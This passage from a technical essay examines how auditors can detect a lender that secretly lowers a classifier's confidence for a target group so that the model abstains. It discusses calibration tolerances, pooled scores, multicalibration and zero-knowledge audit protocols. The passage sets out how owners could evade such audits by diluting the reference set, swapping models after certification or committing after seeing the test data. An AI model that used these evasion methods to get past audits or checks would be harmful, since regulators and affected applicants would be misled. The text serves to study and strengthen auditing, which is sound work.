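The better the owner hides the manipulation, the less precisely it singles out the target group. On UTKFace, raising ε from 0.15 to 0.5 cuts the calibration gap from 0.33 to 0.22, but the overlap between the target group's confidence and everyone else's rises from 0.11 to 0.56. On Credit, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the gap from 0.11 to 0.07, and the overlap rises less, from 0.12 to 0.28.

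An owner who sets a higher, more cautious threshold τ needs a smaller gap. To withhold answers from a whole group, the owner must keep the model's confidence below τ for every member. If the model is right about a share $a$ of the group, the average gap must be more than $a-\tau$. For the Credit group, where accuracy is 94%, the gap must be more than 0.24 when τ is 0.70 and more than 0.04 when τ is 0.90.

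The gap also almost disappears at ε = 0, in this case because the group's accuracy falls along with the model's confidence. An ordinary accuracy test would expose this on Adult and UTKFace. But on Credit, overall accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, the ECE was 0.014, and the gap in the targeted bin was 0.025. An auditor who allowed deviations of 0.03 and did not check accuracy by group could miss the manipulation. The lender could still identify the good credit risks in this group by keeping a copy of the original model.

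### Choosing a tolerance

No real model is perfectly calibrated, so the auditor has to decide how much calibration error to accept. Rabanser and colleagues suggest, for example, an ECE tolerance between 0.01 and 0.03, but this works poorly on their own results.

| Dataset | ECE of the honest model | ECE of the attacked model | Result at a tolerance of 0.01 | Result at a tolerance of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
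| Synthetic | 0.033 | 0.091 | Both fail | Both fail |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.066 | 0.182 | Both fail | Both fail |
| UTKFace | 0.067 | 0.173 | Both fail | Both fail |
| Credit | 0.009 | 0.029 | Only the attacked model fails | Both pass |
| Adult | 0.011 | 0.023 | Both fail | Both pass |

Only one of the ten comparisons at the two ends of the range separates the honest model from the attacked one. A tolerance of 0.02 would separate them on Credit and Adult, and 0.08 would separate them on the other three datasets. No single tolerance works for all five, because the honest image models have a higher ECE than the attacked Credit and Adult models.

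The paper advises auditors to adapt the tolerance to the domain. Auditors might measure the usual calibration error on representative data after temperature scaling, then set a higher tolerance for images or rare classes. This is sensible, but the auditor needs a model that hasn't been manipulated to compare with, and the lender's own earlier model may have been manipulated too. Training a comparison model on similar loans would be safer.

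Testing each bin separately is stricter than testing the ECE, because an average cannot exceed its largest value. The paper's audit procedure is meant to test the ECE, but its steps compare every bin with the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.03, this rule catches the attacked Adult and Credit models, whose targeted bins have gaps of 0.09 and 0.11. It would also fail the honest synthetic, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace models, whose ECEs exceed 0.03. Rabanser and colleagues do not report the gap in each bin for the honest Credit and Adult models, so the stricter rule's false alarm rate on lending data is unknown.

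Small bins would cause some false alarms by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model had a bin of 25 cases with an average confidence of 0.50, the measured accuracy would differ from 0.50 by more than 0.03 about seven times in ten. An auditor could reduce these alarms by widening the tolerance for small bins and by ignoring bins in which the model is overconfident, since the attack makes a model underconfident.

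### Who is in the reference set

The auditor cannot find a gap for people who are not in the reference set. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by removing more and more of the target group from the set, and the attack became harder to detect on every dataset.

The plots show the effect, and the dilution formula gives a rough estimate of its size. In the Credit experiment, about 194 targeted borrowers share a bin with about 380 others. If the auditor's data contained only a tenth of those targeted borrowers, they would make up 5% of the bin, and the measured gap would fall from 0.11 to about 0.016. Removing roughly four fifths of them is enough to bring the gap below 0.03. The willows would be easier to find, because ten willows among 25 other pictures would still produce a gap of about 0.2, though an auditor might dismiss it as noise in such a small bin.

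A random sample of 10,000 cases contains about 100 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, and usually between 80 and 120. If the model is right about 92 out of 100, its true accuracy for the group is probably within about five percentage points of 92%, which is precise enough to refute a confidence of 0.19, or even 0.60. Measuring the accuracy to within three points takes about 310 members, which requires a random sample of about 31,000 cases. An auditor who already suspects that a particular group is being targeted can collect its members directly, but then has to have guessed the right group.

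The paper considers having the auditor gather the data, which costs more but prevents the owner from choosing easy cases. It also considers having the owner supply the data, which works only if the auditor trusts the owner to provide a representative set.

Conversely, an honest lender could fail an audit based on another region's loans. Fisch and colleagues cite research in which models that were well calibrated on familiar data became considerably miscalibrated on data from a different source. Rabanser and colleagues recommend testing on several reference sets, from different periods and parts of the population.

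### Honest models also fail

Miscalibration for one group is fairly common even without an attacker. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) use data from Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants with a score of seven, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. The version of COMPAS in the study overstated women's risk because its designers had left out gender, and women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories.

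If few owners cheat, most of those who fail an audit can still be honest. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 lenders induce doubt, and that an audit fails 90% of them and 20% of the honest lenders. Then 90 cheats and 1,980 honest lenders would fail, so only about 4% of the failures would involve cheating.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that a failed audit is not by itself evidence of induced uncertainty, and write that it should lead to further investigation. The investigator could check whether the model is underconfident rather than overconfident, whether the affected people have something in common, and whether the lender's training code treats them differently.

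The audit is useful even if nobody establishes intent, because once an auditor shows the lender the gap, the lender can no longer say it didn't know.

### Calibrated scores that withhold useful information

More seriously, an owner can deny service with a perfectly calibrated score. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse black applicants. Within each postcode, black and white applicants default equally often, but black applicants tend to live in postcodes with more defaults. The bank bases its risk scores on postcode alone and ignores income and credit history. The scores are calibrated, because people with the same score default equally often whatever their race, but the bank can still use them to refuse nearly all black applicants, including creditworthy ones. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood.

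The same method works on a confidence score. The invented lender's model is right about 184 of the 200 people in the target group. Suppose an honest version of the model would divide them as follows.

| Applicants | Predictions that are right | Honest confidence | Pooled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 with steady records | 147 (98%) | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 50 with patchy records | 37 (74%) | 0.74 | 0.92 |
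| All 200 | 184 (92%) | 0.92 on average | 0.92 |

Now the lender gives all 200 a confidence of 0.92, the group's average accuracy. The model is right about exactly 92% of them, so its calibration error for the group is zero. With τ at 0.95, the honest model would answer the 150 with steady records, but the pooled score makes the model abstain on all 200.

The bank in the redlining example loses money because it turns away good customers without knowing who they are. A lender that pools only the confidence scores can keep the individual predictions and store the honest scores in another file. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which set out the argument about calibrated scores a year earlier, found no evidence that organisations had intentionally ignored relevant information when building risk scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that inexperienced designers can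 produce the same effect by leaving out important predictors.

Coarse reporting makes this manipulation easier. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example in which each defendant's risk is reported only as low, medium or high, with different cutoffs for two groups. The categories are calibrated, but a judge who detains everyone rated high holds one group to a stricter standard. A lender that reported confidence only at these three levels could do much the same.

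Calibration does limit this kind of denial if it holds within the group. The accuracy of the withheld predictions then equals their average confidence, which is below τ. So more than a share $1-\tau$ of the withheld predictions must be wrong, and the group has only so many wrong predictions to supply. If the model is right about a share $a$ of the group, it follows that

$$
\text{share of the group withheld}<\frac{1-a}{1-\tau}.
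$$

With $a=0.92$ and τ = 0.80, the formula gives 40%, so the lender could withhold answers from fewer than 80 of the 200. At τ = 0.95 it gives 160%, which sets no limit. An auditor who relies on calibration should therefore ask the lender to justify a high threshold. By Chow's rule, τ = 0.95 is right only if a review is one-twentieth as bad as a wrong answer, and a slow and demanding review is probably far worse than that for the applicant.

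*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) divides a model's average error into three parts: a calibration loss, a "grouping loss" that arises when cases with the same confidence have different chances of being right, and an irreducible loss from chance in the outcomes. The grouping loss measures what pooling hides. For the 200 applicants, measured by squared error, the pooled score has a calibration loss of zero, a grouping loss of 0.011 and an irreducible loss of 0.063. The honest score has only the irreducible loss.

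Pooling is hard to measure because nobody observes the true chance that the classifier is right about an individual. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take the cases at one confidence level, divide them into regions with similar features, and compare accuracy between regions, which gives a minimum for the grouping loss. They found such losses in standard image and language networks, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of data. Pooling can therefore happen by accident, so finding it doesn't prove intent, and neither does finding an ordinary calibration gap.

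### Calibration within every group

Checking groups one at a time deals with dilution but requires the auditor to pick the groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a large family at once. Applied to a confidence score, with a tolerance α and a family of groups $\mathcal{C}$, it means

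$$
\Big|\Pr\big(\hat y(x)=y\,\big|\,x\in S,\ s(x)=t\big)-t\Big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every group } S\in\mathcal{C}\text{ and every confidence level } t.
$$

(The full definition allows exceptions for a small part of each group.) The family might contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes, or every group defined by a small decision tree. The groups can overlap and don't have to involve a protected attribute. One such group would be borrowers under 35 with a credit score below 600 and a home improvement loan. The attacked Credit model's gap within this group is about 0.34, since no other borrowers are included to dilute or cancel it.

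Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also considered pooling, in which an algorithm gives every member of a group the group's average. The algorithm remains perfectly calibrated on that group but hurts its qualified members. Multicalibration prevents this if some group in the family picks out the qualified members. Suppose the 150 applicants with steady records are those who have been in the same job for more than five years. The model is right about 98% of them at a confidence of 0.92, a gap of 0.06. With a tolerance of 0.03, the lender would have to raise the model's confidence on them to at least 0.95, and the model would then answer them.

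To achieve multicalibration, an algorithm looks for a group and a confidence level with too large a gap, shifts the scores of those cases to close it, and repeats until it finds no more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that applying this method to any finished model does not increase its squared error and makes the model only slightly larger. An honest lender would therefore lose little if a regulator required multicalibration.

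An auditor can search for violations by training a second model to predict how wrong the first will be. The pooled score implies the same expected squared error, 0.074, for each of the 200 applicants. A second model that used job history could predict 0.023 for the 150 and 0.225 for the other 50, and its predictions would match the outcomes. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025) prove that a second model can improve on the first model's own estimate of its error exactly when the first model is not multicalibrated. In their experiments, a second model could better predict the errors of models with larger multicalibration errors. These results give a firmer basis to the test for ranking error that Rabanser and Papernot proposed.

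The search takes a lot of data. Detecting the gap of 0.06 among applicants with steady records requires about 120 of them if the auditor already knows which group to check, and about 700 if the auditor searches a million groups and corrects for the number of tests. Training a multicalibrated model also takes a lot of data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that reducing the error tenfold takes about a thousand times as much data, compared with a hundred times for a small, fixed set of groups.

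*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that estimating a given model's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated model. An auditor might therefore do better to correct the lender's scores with the iterative method and see which group's confidence scores rise most. If the correction raises one group's scores from 0.60 to 0.94, the auditor has found the gap without measuring every group.

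Models trained without manipulation can still fail a calibration test, and multicalibration does not remove that objection. A search through a million groups will find more unintended gaps than a single overall test, since it checks more places where a model can be wrong. But it also lets the auditor name the people affected and the size of the gap. Because the lender can correct such gaps easily, it has a weaker excuse for leaving a known one in place.

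The auditor can answer the objection about pooled scores by separating the 150 applicants from the other 50, but only if the reference set records job history or something closely related to it. A lender that based its scores on postcode and handed over a file containing only postcodes would pass the check. The auditor therefore needs every field the lender collected from applicants, including those the model does not use.

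## Checking calibration when the model is secret

A lender will rarely hand its model to an auditor, because competitors could copy it and it may reveal details about the people whose records the lender used to train it. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi argue in *OATH* (2024) that companies will never adopt an audit that exposes their models or their data.

The auditor could instead send the lender a reference set and ask for the model's predictions and confidence scores. But a lender that had lowered its model's confidence for one group could run a clean copy of the model on these cases, or make up the scores. It would then pass the calibration check while still using the manipulated model on applicants.

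Confidential Guardian, the defence that Rabanser and colleagues built against their own attack, is designed to stop the lender from submitting made-up scores. The lender locks in a model without revealing it, then proves that this model's confidence matches its accuracy on the reference set.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The lender runs the model through a scrambling function and publishes the short result, called a commitment. The commitment is "hiding", meaning nobody can learn anything about the model from it, and "binding", meaning the lender cannot later produce a different model that fits it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that an auditor who has approved a model can sign its commitment, so that customers know which model passed.

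A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The statement might be "the committed model gives this applicant a confidence of at least 0.70". Such a proof has three properties:

- Completeness: an honest owner can convince the auditor of any true statement.
- Soundness: an owner cannot convince the auditor of a false statement, even by breaking the rules of the protocol, except with a negligible chance.
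- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns only that the statement is true, even if the auditor breaks the rules.

Confidential Guardian gets these properties by attaching a tag to every hidden number. For a hidden number $x$, the owner holds $x$ and a tag $M$, and the auditor holds two secret keys, $K$ and $\Delta$. They satisfy

$$
M=K+\Delta x,
$$

where the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do at twelve. Take the small prime 101, with Δ = 37 and $K$ = 20. The hidden number 5 has the tag 20 + 185 = 205, which wraps around to 3. To pass the number off as 6, the owner would have to present the tag 40, which is the old tag plus Δ. The owner doesn't know Δ, and real systems use numbers so large that guessing is hopeless. The auditor, for its part, cannot work out $x$ without seeing $M$.

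Adding two tags gives a valid tag for the sum of the two hidden numbers, so the owner and auditor can total a column of hidden figures without revealing any of them. To multiply two hidden numbers, they have to exchange messages. A calibration check consists mostly of sums and so requires few messages, but a neural network performs a great many multiplications.

### The protocol step by step

The reference set, the number of bins and the tolerance α are public. The protocol then runs as follows:

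1. The owner commits to the model.
2. For each reference case, the owner commits to the features and the true class, and proves that the committed model produces certain class probabilities. The probabilities stay hidden, as do the predicted class and the confidence score that follow from them.
3. The owner proves which bin the case belongs in, without revealing it. Three hidden arrays have one entry for each bin: the number of cases, the sum of their confidence scores and the number of correct predictions. The protocol updates all three without showing the auditor which entry changed.
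4. For each bin, the protocol tests whether the gap between accuracy and average confidence is within the tolerance. Multiplying both sides by the number of cases gives an equivalent test without division:

$$
\big|\text{correct}-\text{sum of confidences}\big|\le \alpha\times\text{cases}.
$$

5. The owner opens a single hidden value, which shows whether every bin passed.

The table applies the test to the ten past loans from earlier, with a tolerance of 0.10.

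| Bin | Cases | Sum of confidences | Correct | Difference | Allowed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 | 2.10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 5 | 4.55 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The model fails because of its top bin, but the auditor would see only "fail". This protects the lender's secrets but makes the result hard to use, because the auditor could not tell whether the model is overconfident, as it is here, or underconfident, as Mirage would make it. The protocol could ignore overconfident bins, as suggested earlier, by testing only whether the number of correct predictions exceeds the sum of confidences by too much. The ten loans would then pass. The protocol could also keep separate arrays for each group of people. Rabanser and colleagues tested neither change, but both add only sums and comparisons, so they should add little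 computation compared with the proofs about the network.

Proving that the lender ran its model correctly would not be enough, because a Mirage model run correctly still produces low confidence for the target group. Proving that the lender trained the model in an approved way would give more assurance. Rabanser and colleagues dismissed that option in 2025 as infeasible except for simple models, and it is still slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step of a large language model takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

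### What an audit costs

Rabanser and colleagues give the cost per reference case. Multiplying by the size of each reference set gives the cost of a whole audit.

| Dataset | Cases | Time per case | Data exchanged per case | Time for the audit | Data for the audit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 420 | 0.033 s | 0.44 MB | 14 seconds | 0.2 GB | Measured |
| Credit | 9,000 | 0.42 s | 2.79 MB | About 1 hour | 25 GB | Measured |
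| Adult | 9,769 | 0.73 s | 4.84 MB | About 2 hours | 47 GB | Measured |
| UTKFace | 4,741 | 333 s | 1.27 GB | About 18 days | 6 TB | Estimated |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | Under 333 s | Under 1.27 GB | Under 39 days | Under 13 TB | Estimated |

The measured figures exclude network delays because one laptop ran both the owner's and the auditor's sides. Sending 25 GB over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would add roughly half an hour. For a lender with a small model, the audit would still take only an afternoon.

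The image figures are rough estimates based partly on Mystique, a 2021 system for proving what a neural network computed. The network used for UTKFace is ResNet-50. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists a Mystique proof for the larger ResNet-101 at 262 seconds and 0.99 GB, which is less than the estimate for ResNet-50. Franzese and colleagues put ResNet-101 at about nine minutes.

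The eighteen days can also be shortened. Each case is proved separately, so a hundred computers could finish in under five hours. Rabanser and colleagues suggest splitting the work this way or using a smaller reference set. With 500 faces from UTKFace, the proofs would take two days on one machine, and the set would include about 115 white men, which is enough for the check. But 500 pictures from CIFAR-100 would include only about five willows, which is too few.

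Newer systems prove image classification much faster:

- *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that zkPyTorch takes 2.2 seconds per image for VGG-16, an image network with 15 million parameters. An earlier system, zkCNN, took 88.3 seconds. At 2.2 seconds per face, the UTKFace audit would take about three hours, though VGG-16 is a different network and the hardware differs too.
- Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, cover a wide range of models, including ResNet-50. Their proofs are at least three times smaller than Mystique's, and combining many small proofs in parallel cut the proving time by up to six times.
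- Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, split a network into blocks of layers and prove the blocks at the same time. Neighbouring blocks share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so the owner cannot swap those values. On three image networks this was up to 3.25 times faster than zkCNN.

Proving a model's response still takes far longer than producing it. Sanjaya and colleagues found that an earlier prover took 147.7 seconds to prove a response from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Producing the response took less than a tenth of a second on the same machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, describes proof systems for language models as early-stage infrastructure. But the gap is closing quickly. Xia and colleagues, writing in November, list a commercial system, Attestable, that proves 53 tokens (word fragments) per second for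 a model with 31 billion parameters.

Many of these newer systems also produce a short proof that anyone can check in seconds. In Confidential Guardian, by contrast, the auditor holds secret keys, so the proof convinces only that auditor, and applicants have to trust the auditor's report of the result.

Instead of using such proofs, an auditor could have the lender run its model inside trusted hardware, a sealed part of a chip that provides evidence of which program it is running. Xia and colleagues note that this is fast but requires trust in the chip's maker.

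### What a pass leaves open

A pass shows that the committed model was calibrated, within the tolerance, on the reference set. The score may still be pooled across groups, or the target group may be missing from the data, as the last section explained. A pass also does not show that the decision an applicant receives matches the audited model's output.

The lender might pass the audit with a clean model and then use another one for its customers. Luck and colleagues describe the standard remedy, in which the lender publishes the commitment to the approved model and sends each customer's answer with a proof that this model produced it from the customer's own data.

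For abstention, the proof would have to establish that

$$
s(x)<\tau
$$

for this applicant, with the committed model and a committed threshold. The applicant would learn that the model really was unsure by its own published standard, without learning the score. None of the systems discussed here offers this proof, but it looks affordable for a small loan model. The Credit audit took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 MB per case, on average over a batch, and a single proof might cost somewhat more.

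The lender would also have to commit to everything else that decides who gets an answer. Confidential Guardian tests the highest class probability, so a lender could pass with an unmanipulated model and still turn people away with a separate filter or a higher threshold for one group. If the commitment covered only the model, even a valid proof about the model would not rule this out.

A smaller problem affects applicants close to the threshold. Chen and colleagues explain that proof systems usually replace a model's ordinary decimal arithmetic with a rougher, fixed-precision version. The model's confidence for an applicant might be 0.6999 in one version and 0.7001 in the other. The lender could avoid disputes by using the fixed-precision version for its real decisions too.

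### OATH: checking the answers that clients received

Franzese and colleagues designed OATH to catch an owner who switches models after an audit, without attaching a slow proof to every answer. It certifies fairness between two groups, usually as statistical parity.

The protocol has three phases. In the first, the owner commits to a model and proves that it treats the two groups alike on a calibration dataset. In the second, each client who uses the service signs the query, the owner signs the answer, and the client sends the auditor a commitment to both. The signatures show who is lying if the records later disagree. In the third, the owner proves that the decisions were fair across all the recorded queries. The auditor then picks a random sample from each group, and for each sampled query the owner proves that the certified model gives the recorded answer and that the record matches the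 client's commitment.

Suppose an owner cheats by enough to shift the measured fairness gap by ε. (This ε has nothing to do with the one in Mirage.) If the auditor checks ν queries from each group, the chance of catching the owner is at least

$$
1-\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^{\nu}.
$$

With 3,800 checks per group, an owner who shifts the gap by one percentage point escapes detection about five times in a billion. (The paper gives the same odds for 1,000 checks, but the formula gives 0.7%, which is still small.) The number of checks does not have to grow with the number of clients, so fewer checks are needed per client as the service grows.

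For a simple model, clients waited about a quarter of a second for an authenticated answer. The final audit of 7,600 queries took about 84 minutes on a laptop.

As it stands, OATH would not detect Mirage, because statistical parity ignores abstentions. If the model giving an answer counted as the favourable outcome, the same counters would measure the difference in coverage between two groups. Franzese and colleagues did not try this, and the auditor would still have to pick the right groups.

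The random checks are more useful here, because they don't depend on guessing the target. In the earlier example, the lender wants to turn away 200 of 10,000 applicants. Suppose it uses a second model to abstain on those 200. If all of them are women and half of the applicants are women, 4% of the answers to women are false. A hundred random checks among the women would find at least one false answer more than 98% of the time.

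The checks work only if clients take part, because their software has to sign each query and send the auditor a commitment. OATH also assumes that the lender cannot invent clients or collude with them. The checks also do not help if the committed model is itself a Mirage model, because every answer would match it.

### FairProof: a certificate for each decision

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives every client a personal certificate. The owner commits to one model before deployment. Each answer comes with a proof that this model produced it and a number that measures how little the answer depends on sensitive features such as sex.

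That number is a distance. If an applicant's certificate is 0.5, the model would give the same predicted class to anyone whose other features lie within 0.5 of the applicant's, whatever their sex. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and behave like a linear formula inside each one. The owner uses this structure to compute the distance, with an algorithm that starts in the applicant's region and searches outwards until it reaches the nearest border where the predicted class changes. The owner reports a cautious estimate because the exact distance would be much harder to prove.

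On the German Credit data, a certificate took 1.17 minutes and 43.5 KB on average. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of two to eight neurons. The search may have to cross a huge number of regions in a larger network, and Yadav and colleagues say the method may not be practical for very large models.

Unlike Confidential Guardian, FairProof ties each answer to the committed model. But its certificate concerns the predicted class, which Mirage does not change, so an applicant could receive an excellent certificate for a prediction that the lender then withholds. A certificate for the choice between answering and abstaining would be closer to what an applicant needs. It would still miss a target group that the model recognises indirectly, as the UTKFace model recognises white men from photographs, because FairProof can vary only features that the model takes as inputs.

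| System | What the owner proves | Whose cases | Time | Detects Mirage? | Ties answers to the committed model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential Guardian | Confidence matches accuracy in every bin | The reference set | 0.42 s per case on Credit | Often, if the group is in the reference set and the tolerance suits the model | No |
| OATH | Two groups get favourable decisions at similar rates | Real clients, with random checks | 0.25 s per client, then 84 minutes | No | Yes, for nearly all answers |
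| FairProof | The predicted class does not depend on sensitive features near this person | Each client | 1.17 minutes per case | No | Yes, for every answer |

OATH's checks show that clients get the committed model, and Confidential Guardian's calibration test looks for induced uncertainty in that model. The two methods are complementary, but nobody seems to have combined them.

### Committing before the owner sees the test data

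In July 2026, Luck and colleagues showed that a valid certificate can be poor evidence of how a model behaves in use. An owner who knows the audit data before committing to a model can pass the audit with one that behaves quite differently on new cases from the same population. In one experiment, a model passed with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but was right less than 30% of the time on fresh data. Models certified as fair could also treat groups very unequally after deployment. In some cases, the owner needed to know only part of the audit data.

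The cryptography worked, and every proof was true of the audit data. The mistake was to assume that the proofs also held for everyone else. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because the schemes allow public test data or do not say when the owner sees the data. They rate OATH and FairProof as resistant. Both check real clients' cases, but their guarantees cover only those cases.

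The remedy is to change the order of events. The owner commits to its model first. The auditor then draws a random sample that is independent of the model and its training data, and only after that does the owner prove how the model performs on it. For accuracy, Luck and colleagues show how much such a test guarantees. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$ and accepts any model whose error on $n$ fresh cases is at most $t+\delta$. A good model then fails, and a model with a true error rate above $t+2\delta$ passes, each with a probability of at most

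$$
2e^{-2n\delta^2}.
$$

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, that is less than one in a thousand.

Confidential Guardian is not among the nine schemes, although Franzese and Papernot worked on both it and the July result. In its protocol as printed, the reference set is public from the start and the owner commits afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues recommend using data that the owner has not seen, but the protocol does not enforce this. Luck and colleagues did not test calibration, but their argument applies to any property that an auditor measures on a fixed set of cases, so a calibration certificate based on a known reference set deserves little trust. Having the auditor reveal the reference set only after the owner has committed would fix this without changing the rest of the protocol.

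Checking calibration takes more fresh data than checking accuracy, because the test has to be precise within each bin. The targeted bin in the Credit experiment held roughly 570 of the 9,000 cases. For that bin alone, the formula gives a δ of about 0.08 at the same small failure probability, not much less than the gap of 0.11 that the attack produced. Reducing δ to 0.02 would take 10,000 cases in that bin, or about 157,000 loans in all. The formula assumes the worst case, so fewer would usually be enough. Running the proof on all 157,000 loans would take only about 18 hours on a laptop.

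Finding the loans is harder, because the lender must not have seen them before. The auditor cannot use a public benchmark, which the lender can download, or the lender's own old loans. It is also not safe to reuse a set, because the lender sees the cases during the first audit. Each time the lender retrains its model, it needs a new commitment and the auditor needs new data.

One possible source is people who apply after the lender has committed. Their applications are fresh, but it takes months or years to learn who repays, and the lender never learns this about the people it turned away. Some of those rejected will have borrowed elsewhere, so an auditor with access to credit bureau records could find out whether they repaid.
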